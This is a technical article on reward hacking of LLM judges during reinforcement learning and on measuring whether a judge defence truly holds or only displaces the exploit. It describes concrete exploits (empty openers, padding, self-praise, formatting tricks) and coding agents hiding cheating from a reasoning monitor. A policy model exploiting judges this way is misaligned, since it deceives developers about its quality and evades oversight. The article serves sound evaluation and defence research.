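# Measuring whether a defence of an LLM judge holds or only displaces the exploit

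## How LLM judges come to be exploited, and how they are hardened

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output. Developers use LLM judges to evaluate finished systems and to train new ones by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces answers, receives a number for each (the reward), and shifts toward the kind of answer that scored well. A judge that supplies the reward is called the training judge.

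When answers are easy to check, a short program can supply the reward by comparing a final number with the known result or running code against tests. No such program exists for medical advice or an open question in science, and even in mathematics a fixed rule can reject a correct answer because of its format. An LLM judge can score answers in these cases, but it makes mistakes, and a policy trained on its scores can come to rely on those mistakes for reward.

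*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, distinguishes between the true objective and a proxy. The true objective is what developers want from an answer. Nobody observes it during training, so training uses a proxy score instead. Reward hacking occurs when optimization moves the policy toward outputs with a high proxy score and lower true quality, sometimes after a period in which both rose together. An exploit is an output pattern that the judge rewards even though the output does not deserve it.

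DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of the reasoning part of its training, partly because of reward hacking in large-scale runs, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It did use such models for general requests, but limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning.

### From a verdict to a reward

The simplest judge returns yes or no. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that receive a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and decide whether the two answers agree. The reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

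Judging is harder without a reference answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gave the judge only a grade-school maths problem and a proposed solution, and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the difference between the judge's scores for "Yes" and "No", rescaled to between 0 and 1. Such a judge can rely only on how plausible the solution looks, unless it can solve the problem itself.

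For open-ended answers, developers write down what a good answer looks like. Some use general principles, as in Constitutional AI, where a model critiques and revises outputs according to a list of plain-language rules. Others use a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an LLM guided by a reference answer writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one variant, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, so if a rubric has one of each, an answer that meets only the essential and important criteria earns 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. In another variant, the judge is given the whole rubric and returns a single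 rating from 1 to 10.

A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide, but a language model still makes each decision. If the judge wrongly credits an answer that only touches on the topic of the essential criterion, the answer scores 0.5 in this example without meeting any criterion.

### False positives and false negatives

A judge makes a false positive when it accepts a bad output and a false negative when it rejects a good one. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs it accepts. Zhao and colleagues measured this rate with answers that contain no work. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, accepted punctuation alone in up to 35% of cases. Two large open models, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted the words "Thought process:" in 60% to 90% of cases.

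A rubric judge grades an answer on each criterion separately, and it can get any of these judgments wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. On science prompts, 19.8% of the judgments by the small model GPT-4o-mini were false positives and 4.4% were false negatives. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.5% and 2.4%. These are shares of all judgments, so the false-positive rate, which counts only criteria that the answer fails, must be higher.

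A false negative withholds reward from good work and slows learning, whereas a false positive rewards bad work that the policy can then learn to repeat. How strongly training reinforces that behaviour depends on how the training step calculates its update.

### One training step

Many experiments with LLM judges use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Take one prompt and a group of eight answers:

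1. The policy generates eight answers to the prompt.
2. The judge scores each of them.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clip limits how far one update can go.

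Suppose the judge accepts one of eight answers and rejects the other seven. The mean is 0.125, so the accepted answer is 0.875 above it. Dividing 0.875 by the standard deviation of 0.354 gives an advantage of 2.47. If the judge had accepted four of the eight, each accepted answer would have received an advantage of only 0.94.

| Accepted, of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
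|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.463 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.535 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.463 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.354 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

These values follow the formula for groups of eight in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which uses the sample standard deviation. With the population standard deviation, the lone accepted answer has an advantage of 2.65. This advantage grows with group size. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports an advantage of 3.87 for one accepted answer in 16, compared with 1 in an evenly split group, and finds that the clip hardly reduces the difference.

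GRPO reinforces an accepted answer regardless of why the judge accepted it. In a group of eight answers to a problem that the policy cannot solve, the seven rejected answers may be genuine but incorrect attempts, and the accepted one may be a single colon. The colon then gets about 2.6 times the advantage that a correct answer gets in a group where the judge accepts half the answers.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if all eight answers earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the judge accepts one answer in a hundred on a prompt, all eight answers are rejected in about 92% of groups. Nearly all the other groups contain exactly one accepted answer, so training on that prompt rewards almost nothing except whatever got that answer accepted.

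Some researchers drop the division by the standard deviation because dividing favours prompts whose answers vary little in score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dropping it gives less weight to prompts with a few correct answers among many wrong ones, which may be valuable to learn from. Subtracting the mean alone would still favour the rare accepted answer, giving it 0.875, against 0.5 for an accepted answer in the even group.

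Once an exploit has spread, the same arithmetic keeps it in place. If the judge accepts seven of eight answers, the rejected one gets −2.47, even if it was an honest attempt. A correct answer in that group earns no more than the exploit, so the reward does not push the policy back towards honest answers.

### How an exploit takes hold

Zhao and colleagues found the problem when one of their own training runs collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and contained only openers such as "Solution", but the judge kept accepting them.

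In the same run, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence surged. It measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. To calculate it, take the ratio of an output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the original one, and average the logarithm of that ratio over many outputs sampled from the trained policy. If a policy ends up always producing one string that it originally produced once in a thousand answers, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A large value alone does not show that there is an exploit, because a policy that has learned to solve problems has also moved. Many training recipes subtract a small multiple of the divergence from the objective to keep the policy near its start. DeepSeek used a multiple of 0.001, while Wang and Lyu and colleagues applied no such penalty.

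Other exploits look like ordinary work. In one of Wang's runs, the policy had to find the total number of pictures for three children. It correctly found the three numbers, 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with nearly five times as many parameters as the policy, accepted the solution. In rubric training, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges gave credit for meeting only half of a two-part criterion, for claims that the answer implied but didn't state, and for text that matched only the broad topic.

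A flaw in an LLM judge becomes an exploit only if the policy sometimes produces a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu and colleagues multiply the rate at which the policy produces the pattern by the rate at which the judge accepts it, and call the product the pattern's exposure. In a step with 256 answers, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about six times. In the small policy they studied, the known patterns were so rare (19 among 174,760 answers) that the researchers planted them by fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Their runs therefore show how a pattern spreads once it is present, but give less evidence of how often it would arise unaided.

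They also trained the same policies on easy and hard prompts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of answers on the easy prompts and 19% to 23% on the hard ones, which made an accepted exploit worth about 2.6 times as much on the hard prompts. In seven of twelve matched pairs of runs, an exploit took hold only on the hard prompts, and no pair showed the reverse. The two sets of prompts came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is in the direction that the group arithmetic predicts.

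### Ways of hardening a judge

Hardening is any change to a judge meant to stop it rewarding exploits. (A KL penalty acts on the policy and leaves the judge as it was.) Developers have several methods, and often combine them:

- Adversarial retraining fine-tunes the judge on exploits that carry the label "no". Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept the first sentence of each, and mixed these fragments into 160,000 ordinary training examples.
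- Prompt rules change the judge's instructions, for instance by telling it to reject any answer that shows no work. A developer can also change what the prompt contains: Zhao and colleagues tried leaving out the question, so that the judge had only the reference and the answer to compare.
- Input filters are ordinary code that rejects an output whatever the judge would have made of it. Lyu and colleagues wrote detectors for 14 families of exploits and, in four runs, blocked one pattern by rule.
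- Ensembles combine several verdicts, from different judges or from repeated runs of the same one, by a vote or an average. In *Judging the Judges* (2026) the spread between the judges' scores also enters the training signal.
- Stronger judges replace a small model with a more capable one. Reasoning judges write out an analysis or a critique before they give a score.
- Finer rubrics replace general criteria, such as whether a response is concise, with criteria written for the particular prompt. They can also break a compound criterion into parts and name likely errors as pitfalls.

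Suppose a developer finds that a policy has collapsed into producing "Thought process:", retrains the judge on empty openers of that kind, and restarts training from the same policy. If the phrase doesn't spread this time, the policy may be doing the task. But it may also be a few hundred steps away from finding a variant that the new judge accepts, or it may already be earning its reward with fluent wrong answers. The count of empty openers would be zero in all three cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

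## What it means for a defence to hold, to delay or to displace

To find out whether exploitation has ended, a developer has to take a random sample of the trained policy's outputs and check whether the judge rewarded each one and whether it was any good. Experimenters measure how good an output is with the gold reward, a score they treat as true quality and hide from the policy.

### Two rates

The target exploit is the one the developer wants the defence to stop. Its rate is the share of all outputs that show the exploit's pattern, earn reward and are bad by the gold reward. Lyu and colleagues measure each of their 14 patterns this way. Every ten steps, the policy answers each of 100 problems twice, and a pattern's rate is the share of those 200 outputs that show the pattern, are wrong and pass the judge.

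The total exploitation rate is the share of all outputs, whatever their pattern, that the judge rewards but the gold reward marks as bad. Calculating it requires no list of known exploits, so it includes exploits that nobody foresaw.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide outputs into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. They point out that the share of errors among accepted answers can fall while accepted errors become more common, so a fall in that share can mislead. Suppose that 20% of outputs are accepted errors and 20% are correct, and that after a change the figures are 30% and 60%. Errors then make up a third of accepted answers instead of half, but the total exploitation rate, which is the share of all outputs that are accepted errors, has risen from 20% to 30%. The false-positive rate, which is the share of bad outputs that are accepted,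 has tripled from 25% to 75%, because accepted errors have increased while bad outputs have fallen from 80% to 40% of the sample.

The total also includes ordinary mistakes the judge was already making before training began. Lyu and colleagues therefore record exploitation only when a pattern's rate is at least five points above its level at step 0 in two consecutive evaluations. The total's own level at step 0 can be subtracted in the same way.

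Rubric rewards are fractions, so calling an answer "rewarded but bad" requires a cutoff, which the developer should fix in advance. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cutoff by counting criteria instead of answers. Its overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and a stronger judge rejects.

### An invented example

Suppose a policy has learned to pad its answers, and a developer hardens the judge against padding. The invented numbers below compare two runs of equal length from the same starting policy, one with the original judge and one with the hardened judge.

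| Rewarded but bad, share of all outputs | Before the defence | After the defence | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding (the target) | 30% | 2% | −28 |
| Self-praise | 5% | 25% | +20 |
| Other exploits | 5% | 8% | +3 |
| Total | 40% | 35% | −5 |

The target rate has fallen by 93%. The total has fallen by only an eighth, because 23 of the 28 percentage points (82%) cut from the target rate have reappeared as self-praise and other exploits. More than a third of the policy's outputs still earn undeserved reward, so a report that gave only the first row would wrongly suggest that the defence had almost completely succeeded.

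For the rows to add up, each output must belong to only one row, so there must be a rule for classifying an answer that is both padded and full of self-praise. If such answers were always counted as self-praise, some of the apparent shift would come from the labelling, although the total would be the same under any such rule.

It does need a larger sample. With 200 independent outputs per run, the 95% interval for the drop in padding is about 21 to 35 points, which leaves no doubt that padding fell. For the total, the interval runs from a rise of 4.5 points to a fall of 14.5. With 2,000 outputs it narrows to a fall of between 2 and 8 points. So a sample that is large enough to show that the target fell can be far too small to show whether exploitation did. (These intervals ignore differences between training runs, which add more uncertainty.)

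### Four outcomes

To define the outcomes, fix a threshold for the total exploitation rate and a length of training that the developer intends to use in practice. The test run may be shorter than that. Suppose the target exploit has become rare by the end of the test. One of four things has happened:

- Removal: the true total stays below the threshold for the whole intended length.
- Delay: the total is below the threshold when the test ends but would pass it later within the intended length.
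- Visible displacement: the policy has moved to another pattern that the same judge rewards, and the evaluator recognises those outputs as bad.
- Hidden displacement: the policy has moved to outputs that fool the evaluator as well as the training judge.

| Outcome | Target rate | Measured total | What would tell it from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Low | Low | |
| Delay | Low | Low | A longer run |
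| Visible displacement | Low | High | The measured total |
| Hidden displacement | Low | Low | A better evaluator |

The target rate is low in every row, so it can't support the claim that the defence holds, but the total can if the run is long enough and the evaluator is good enough.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which a length penalty visibly displaced the exploit. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. It also raised the policy's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so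 the penalty caused the change. Overconfidence may not explain all of the lost accuracy, because confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and the penalty may also have cut useful content.

The Fudan survey by Wang and colleagues cites Baker and colleagues' work on coding agents as an example of hidden displacement. A monitor that read the agents' written reasoning caught them cheating. When training began to use the monitor's verdicts, agents could learn to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and keep cheating.

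Delay and displacement can also occur together. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading exploit with a rule in two of their runs, a different one took hold 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

### Exploitable in principle, exploited in practice

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows why it is too much to require a judge that no policy could exploit. It defines a proxy reward as hackable if there are two policies such that one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. In its example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner values these at 1 and 2. If the robot instead earns a point each for the attic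 and the bedroom, no choice of rooms reverses the owner's ranking, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen.

Whether a proxy reward can be hacked depends on which policies are compared. Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward is constant. A hardened LLM judge won't meet that standard. But any finite set of policies allows at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of rewards. Anyone who claims that a defence holds therefore has to specify the starting policy, the training method and the length of training, since these determine which policies the run can reach.

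Skalse and colleagues count any reversal as hackable, however small. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition also needs a threshold for true reward, because a policy can fall short of the best possible result without hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the earlier paper's threshold, which is that reward hacking has occurred if optimizing a reasonable proxy leaves the policy with less true reward than a reference policy earns. If the reference is the policy before reinforcement learning, the invented run with 35% exploitation might not qualify, since its other answers could have improved enough to raise the average true reward. That average and the total exploitation rate measure different things, and several of the cases below need both.

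### Hard cases

Suppose the policy stops inventing medical references and starts padding its answers. The total stays at 40%, but readers are much better off. Lamparth and colleagues call this contaminated success, meaning that true reward rises while the policy shifts towards another feature unrelated to quality. The defence has not ended exploitation, though it may still be worth using. Weighting each exploit by its harm would show the gain, but the developer must choose the weights before seeing the results, because weights chosen afterwards can make almost any defence look good.

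In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) object to combining kinds of reward hacking as different as fooling a learned reward and tampering with a test environment in one rate. A total for one judge covers a narrower range of exploits, but their objection is still a good reason to report a breakdown by pattern beside it. The breakdown can't replace the total because it includes only patterns that someone has thought of.

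Length is harder to classify because answers that grow longer after hardening may also be more complete. A long answer that deserves its score is not an exploit, so a rise in length alone doesn't show displacement. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious only if, with the other features held fixed, it gives no information about true quality. Length often counts as relevant under that test, and they accept that their method will miss some displacement as a result. A graded comparison can estimate how much of a score gain is deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues apply the same rubrics and weights to the training judge's verdicts and to those of a reference panel. If longer answers gained ten points from the judge and four from the panel (invented figures), the panel would support four of those points and the other six would be suspect.

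Treating length as pure bias can also introduce new errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that trying to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can leave it preferring short wrong answers to correct ones.

A judge that rejects everything is useless, even though its total exploitation rate is zero. Moya and colleagues rule this case out by requiring what they call selective control, in which accepted errors become less common but correct answers do not. Their analysis assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer. A hardened judge may reject some, so the count of correct answers must include the rejected ones.

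A defence can reduce hacking and also reduce true task performance. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies a small coding task with a known loophole, every intervention brought hacking below 20%. One of them told the model during training to use the loophole, in the hope that it would behave properly once the instruction was removed. The stricter version of that prompt drove true task reward to zero, and the lenient one left it near 40%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a better result for agents that use tools. Hardening their environment cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% while task success stayed at about 83%. Neither experiment hardened an LLM judge, but both report the exploit rate and task performance, and a test of a hardened judge needs both measurements.

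The policy may also never have tried the exploit. Lyu and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for 300 steps against a judge that accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, and no exploit took hold. Only five of the policy's 76,800 answers were of any known exploit type. If someone had hardened that judge before the run, total exploitation would have been low and the defence would have seemed to work. But the low total would not show that the defence had prevented anything. To show that, we would need a matching run without the defence in which exploitation does take hold.

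### From a lower count to a defence that held

The usual argument for a defence has four premises, and reports often state only the first:

1. The target exploit fell.
2. The test would have seen other exploits.
3. The policy was under as much pressure to earn reward as before.
4. Gold quality rose or stayed level.

Therefore, the defence held.

To show that a defence made its target exploit less frequent, a developer needs outputs from policies trained with and without the defence, and a detector checked against human labels. In Lyu and colleagues' study, two annotators working blind labelled 150 outputs, and the detectors matched every label. A fixed set of test answers can't replace the trained policy's outputs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same scores on a fixed set are compatible with successful mitigation, contaminated success, displacement or overcorrection, depending on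 the policy that training starts from. This is true even if the test includes the true reward of every answer.

To claim that the test would have detected other exploits, evaluators need gold labels for a random sample of all outputs. Tracking other features, such as confidence or flattery, helps to identify how the policy's behaviour has shifted, but a clean result covers only the features tracked. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published methods for removing biases and found none with enough reported evidence to certify success. For twelve of them, the papers reported better quality in the trained policy but not the changes in other features that could reveal displacement.

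A developer can also check the measurement itself by planting an exploit and seeing whether the measurement detects it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment for this purpose, where they add known biases to a judge and observe when the policy begins to exploit them. Catching a planted bias shows that the measurement can work, but it is weaker evidence that the measurement would catch exploits that look like good answers.

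Two training runs with the same settings can still put different amounts of optimisation pressure on the judge. A stricter judge may reject all eight answers in many more groups, and under GRPO those groups provide no reward signal. Hardening the judge can also change the scale of the reward. In a recipe that has a KL penalty and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, halving every reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty. KL divergence is a poor measure of pressure because, as the Fudan survey notes, a policy can adopt an easy exploit such as flattery without moving far from the reference model.

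Yang and colleagues' defence removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. They use the reward on the training task to check that the defence isn't just slowing training down. On science prompts, their largest policy reached an average reward of 95.7% on the full rubric when the defence dropped about half of the criteria, compared with 94.8% without the defence. The defended policy learned to satisfy the training judge just as well, so weaker training doesn't explain the difference in quality.

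That quality "rose" relative to the undefended policy but fell from its own earlier peak. Late in training, the stronger judge gave the defended policy 57.4% on new research questions and the undefended one 50.4%. Both had peaked near step 200, and by step 600 the defended policy had lost 16.4 points and the undefended policy 21.5, so the defence reduced the decline but did not stop it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge also makes mistakes, so this premise is only as reliable as the judge that supplies the gold score.

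The choice of task matters too. In the length-penalty experiment, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, while accuracy on open-ended questions collapsed. A developer who measured gold quality only with multiple-choice questions would have accepted the fourth premise.

Even if all four premises are true, they support only the conclusion that the defence held for this policy, under this training method, for as long as the run lasted. They would also be true of a run that ended 50 steps before a new exploit took hold, because its data would stop before the onset.

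## Why scores from the training judge cannot show that a defence works

When a developer trains a policy against a hardened judge, the judge scores every output, which gives the developer thousands of scores. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and a new exploit raises it just as better answers do. A higher average score therefore doesn't show that the defence worked, even if the old exploit is gone.

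### Two explanations for one curve

An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. A rising score from the training judge is about equally likely whether the policy improved or cheated. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calls the training rubric's score "guaranteed to rise" and therefore uninformative on this point. (Training can also fail, so the guarantee is a little overstated.)

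Some algebra shows what is missing. For a judge that answers yes or no, let *q* be the share of outputs that are good by the gold reward, *t* the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and *f* its false-positive rate. The share of all outputs it accepts is then

*A* = *tq* + *f*(1 − *q*).

Developers see only *A* during training. Both *t* and *f* depend on what the policy writes, so a developer cannot measure them once and reuse those values to solve for *q*. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checkers. One of those studies, which involved no reinforcement learning, found that a checker's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger.

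Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good outputs and 85% of all outputs (both invented figures), so the training score is 85%. If its false-positive rate is 32%, then 84% of the outputs are good and the total exploitation rate is 5%. If its false-positive rate is 83%, the training score is still 85%, but only 17% of the outputs are good and the total exploitation rate is 69%.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The reward came from an evaluator model's replies to questions about each answer, such as whether it was correct. It kept rising because the policy had learned to get a "Yes" for incorrect solutions.

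The same thing can happen without any change to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes self-improving agents for legal and code review, in which one language model rewrites an agent's prompt and keeps the versions that a judge scores highest. The judge gave higher scores to rationales with certain keywords, so the rewriting model made the agent open every rationale with boilerplate containing them. The pass rate for rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying defects.

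### Three meanings of "held-out"

Papers often answer this worry by reporting a held-out score. The phrase can refer to three different tests:

- New prompts, same judge: the training judge scores answers to prompts that the policy never saw in training.
- New judge, same rubric: a judge that never supplied the reward applies the criteria used in training.
- New judge, new criterion: a judge that never supplied the reward measures something else, such as overall quality or agreement with a known answer.

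Testing on new prompts can reveal that a policy has memorised particular mistakes that its judge accepts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". One of their graders accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for a policy to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35% to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted on the training questions.

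Exploits that rely on an answer's form carry over to new prompts. When Yue and Vance used a grader that rewarded long answers, the policy also gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. Empty openers and self-praise carry over too, since the policy can add them to an answer on any subject. If the judge rewards them on the training prompts, it will probably reward them on new prompts as well, so the held-out score will rise along with the training score.

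*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that reward on held-out prompts tracked the training reward, and takes this as evidence that the improvement was not confined to the training prompts. That is fair, but it leaves open whether the policy learned to answer well or only to get high scores from the judge. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure agreement with humans or other judges. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that the training judge's score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. It also used those prompts to choose the best checkpoint, which tends to inflate the result. A second evaluation, with newly sampled answers and a different judge, also showed an increase, but the paper calls it inconclusive.

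In Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi defends this as evidence of generalisation, but the held-out gain is only two cases. The same judging setup also scored both groups, so a trick that worked on the judge in both groups would have produced similar gains too.

Evaluating with a different judge removes errors peculiar to the training judge. Yang and colleagues use a stronger judge from another model family, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a larger model only for evaluation. *QUBRIC* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluating judge in its main experiments. That model was later retired, so a supplementary experiment that varied the training judge used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for evaluation. The two sets of scores cannot be compared directly. A comparison of policies before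 and after hardening needs the same evaluating judge for both.

If the rubric is faulty, a better judge will only apply it more accurately. Gupta and Joshi cite Mahmoud and colleagues, who found that training against a strong judge did not increase the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The new judge may also be less independent than it looks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for instance, the gold-standard judge also labelled the data that trained the training judges.

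Scoring answers by a new criterion can expose faults in the training rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics* gives two other judges the question, a gold answer and the policy's answer, and asks for an overall rating from 1 to 10. It argues that a policy could not raise this rating by repeating what worked in training. That holds for tricks that depend on the rubric's wording, but a confident tone or neat formatting may raise ratings under any criterion. Exact-answer tests avoid this problem where they exist, but they cover only part of what a policy for open-ended tasks has to do. *Judging the Judges* includes one such test, the difficult multiple-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond, as well as rubric scores.

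### The SimpleQA case

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes an exploit that a held-out benchmark did not reveal because the training judge also scored the benchmark. Su compared 16 training runs, pairing each of four base models with each of four reward mixtures. One run trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using only rewards from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one, and the model received 1 for a verdict of "correct" and 0 for anything else.

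After about 400 uneventful training steps, the share of answers judged correct rose within a few hundred steps from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. GPT-4o supplied the training reward and also scored the evaluation. SimpleQA's prompts were not used in training, but the judge was the same, so the higher score does not show that the policy had acquired new knowledge.

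Su checked the scores by searching each response for the reference answer or its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the results were:

| Policy | Judged correct | Contains the reference | Accepted answers without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% | 12% |
| After training on HotpotQA | 31.3% | 6.7% | 85% |

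The judge accepted about 47 of the trained policy's 150 answers, and about 40 of those did not contain the reference. If the reference match is the gold reward, the total exploitation rate was about 27%, up from less than 1% before training. The match is crude, since it can miss a paraphrase or credit an answer that mentions the right name in passing, but it would have to miss dozens of correct answers to explain the gap between its results and the judge's. Su does not explain why the judge accepted only 31.3% of this sample when the training curve reached about 95%.

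Rerunning the judge did not help, because it made the same mistakes each time. Over five repeats on the same SimpleQA answers, its acceptance rate averaged 33.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections titled "Key context". To test whether this formatting raised its scores, Su had GPT-4o restructure existing answers without changing their content, then had them judged again. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The exploiting policy's score fell by four points on HotpotQA but rose by ten on SimpleQA, so there is only mixed evidence that it had already found the format the judge scores highest. GPT-4o may also have added correct facts while reformatting, and Su does not report how often the rewritten answers matched the reference answers.

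*MetaRubric* (2026) instead changes the content by removing the evidence that a criterion requires, then checks whether the judge still gives credit for that criterion. If it does, the judge was responding to something other than that evidence. Both tests can reveal a judge's errors without a second judge, but only for the features that the experimenter thinks to alter.

Su noticed the exploit because the jump was implausibly large and none of the other 15 runs showed it. A slow rise from 5% to 15% would have looked like learning. Su then replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and saw no further reward hacking in many later runs. However, Su again used the same judge for both training and evaluation. Only one of the 16 runs with the old prompt had shown reward hacking, so the later runs might have shown none even without the change.

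### Accuracy on a fixed benchmark

Another common argument for a hardened judge is its accuracy on outputs that humans have already labelled. This evidence does not rely on the policy's own reward, but high accuracy can still mislead.

Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories until its scores exactly matched the reference labels for 12 of them (80%). On the full suite of 54 directories, the same prompt produced exact matches for 28 (51.9%). If the judge still matched the original 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Some of the drop may come from the labels, because senior engineers labelled the 15 and a model tuned to imitate them labelled the 39. The exact comparison is also somewhat uncertain because Wahi refers to the subset in one place as ten cases.

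A broken judge can score better on a benchmark than a working one. In an early version of Wahi's system, the rewriting model replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the software could not read, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5. Because 3 happened to be close to the human average, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the placeholder prompt as the best one.

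A large, well-labelled benchmark would reduce these problems, but its outputs would still not come from the policy being trained. *ParaAgent* (2026) checks its judge against human labels on 100 reference examples of an agent's work. Agreement is 89% on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on utility, and the paper concludes that the judge provides a reliable reward. But agreement on reference examples is weak evidence of how well the judge scores the rare, odd outputs that a policy may start to produce once the judge rewards them.

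Yue and Vance show how much damage a few false negatives can do. At its default setting, their Qwen judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. They hardened it by raising the confidence it needed to accept an answer, until it accepted as many as an answer key would. A Llama model trained with this stricter judge gave a third as many wrong answers and earned almost the same true reward. It also refused to name 42% of the former states' capitals it had known before training, such as Yugoslavia's.

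The refusals trace back to twelve of the 750 training questions, all about former capitals, which the model had answered correctly. With the judge's other verdicts unchanged, the model refused 5% of new questions of that kind when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. The two sets of verdicts differ on 1.6% of the training questions, so a benchmark that reported only overall accuracy would give the two graders nearly the same score.

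Gupta and Joshi describe two other cases in which a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it trained a policy. In one, a checker was far more accurate than a rule-based one on fixed answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In the other, a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) calls the difference between judging fixed outputs and guiding training an "evaluator–rewarder gap".

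Fixed tests can still identify judges that are too poor to use. In one study covered by the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Passing such a test is a reason to try a judge in training. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning.

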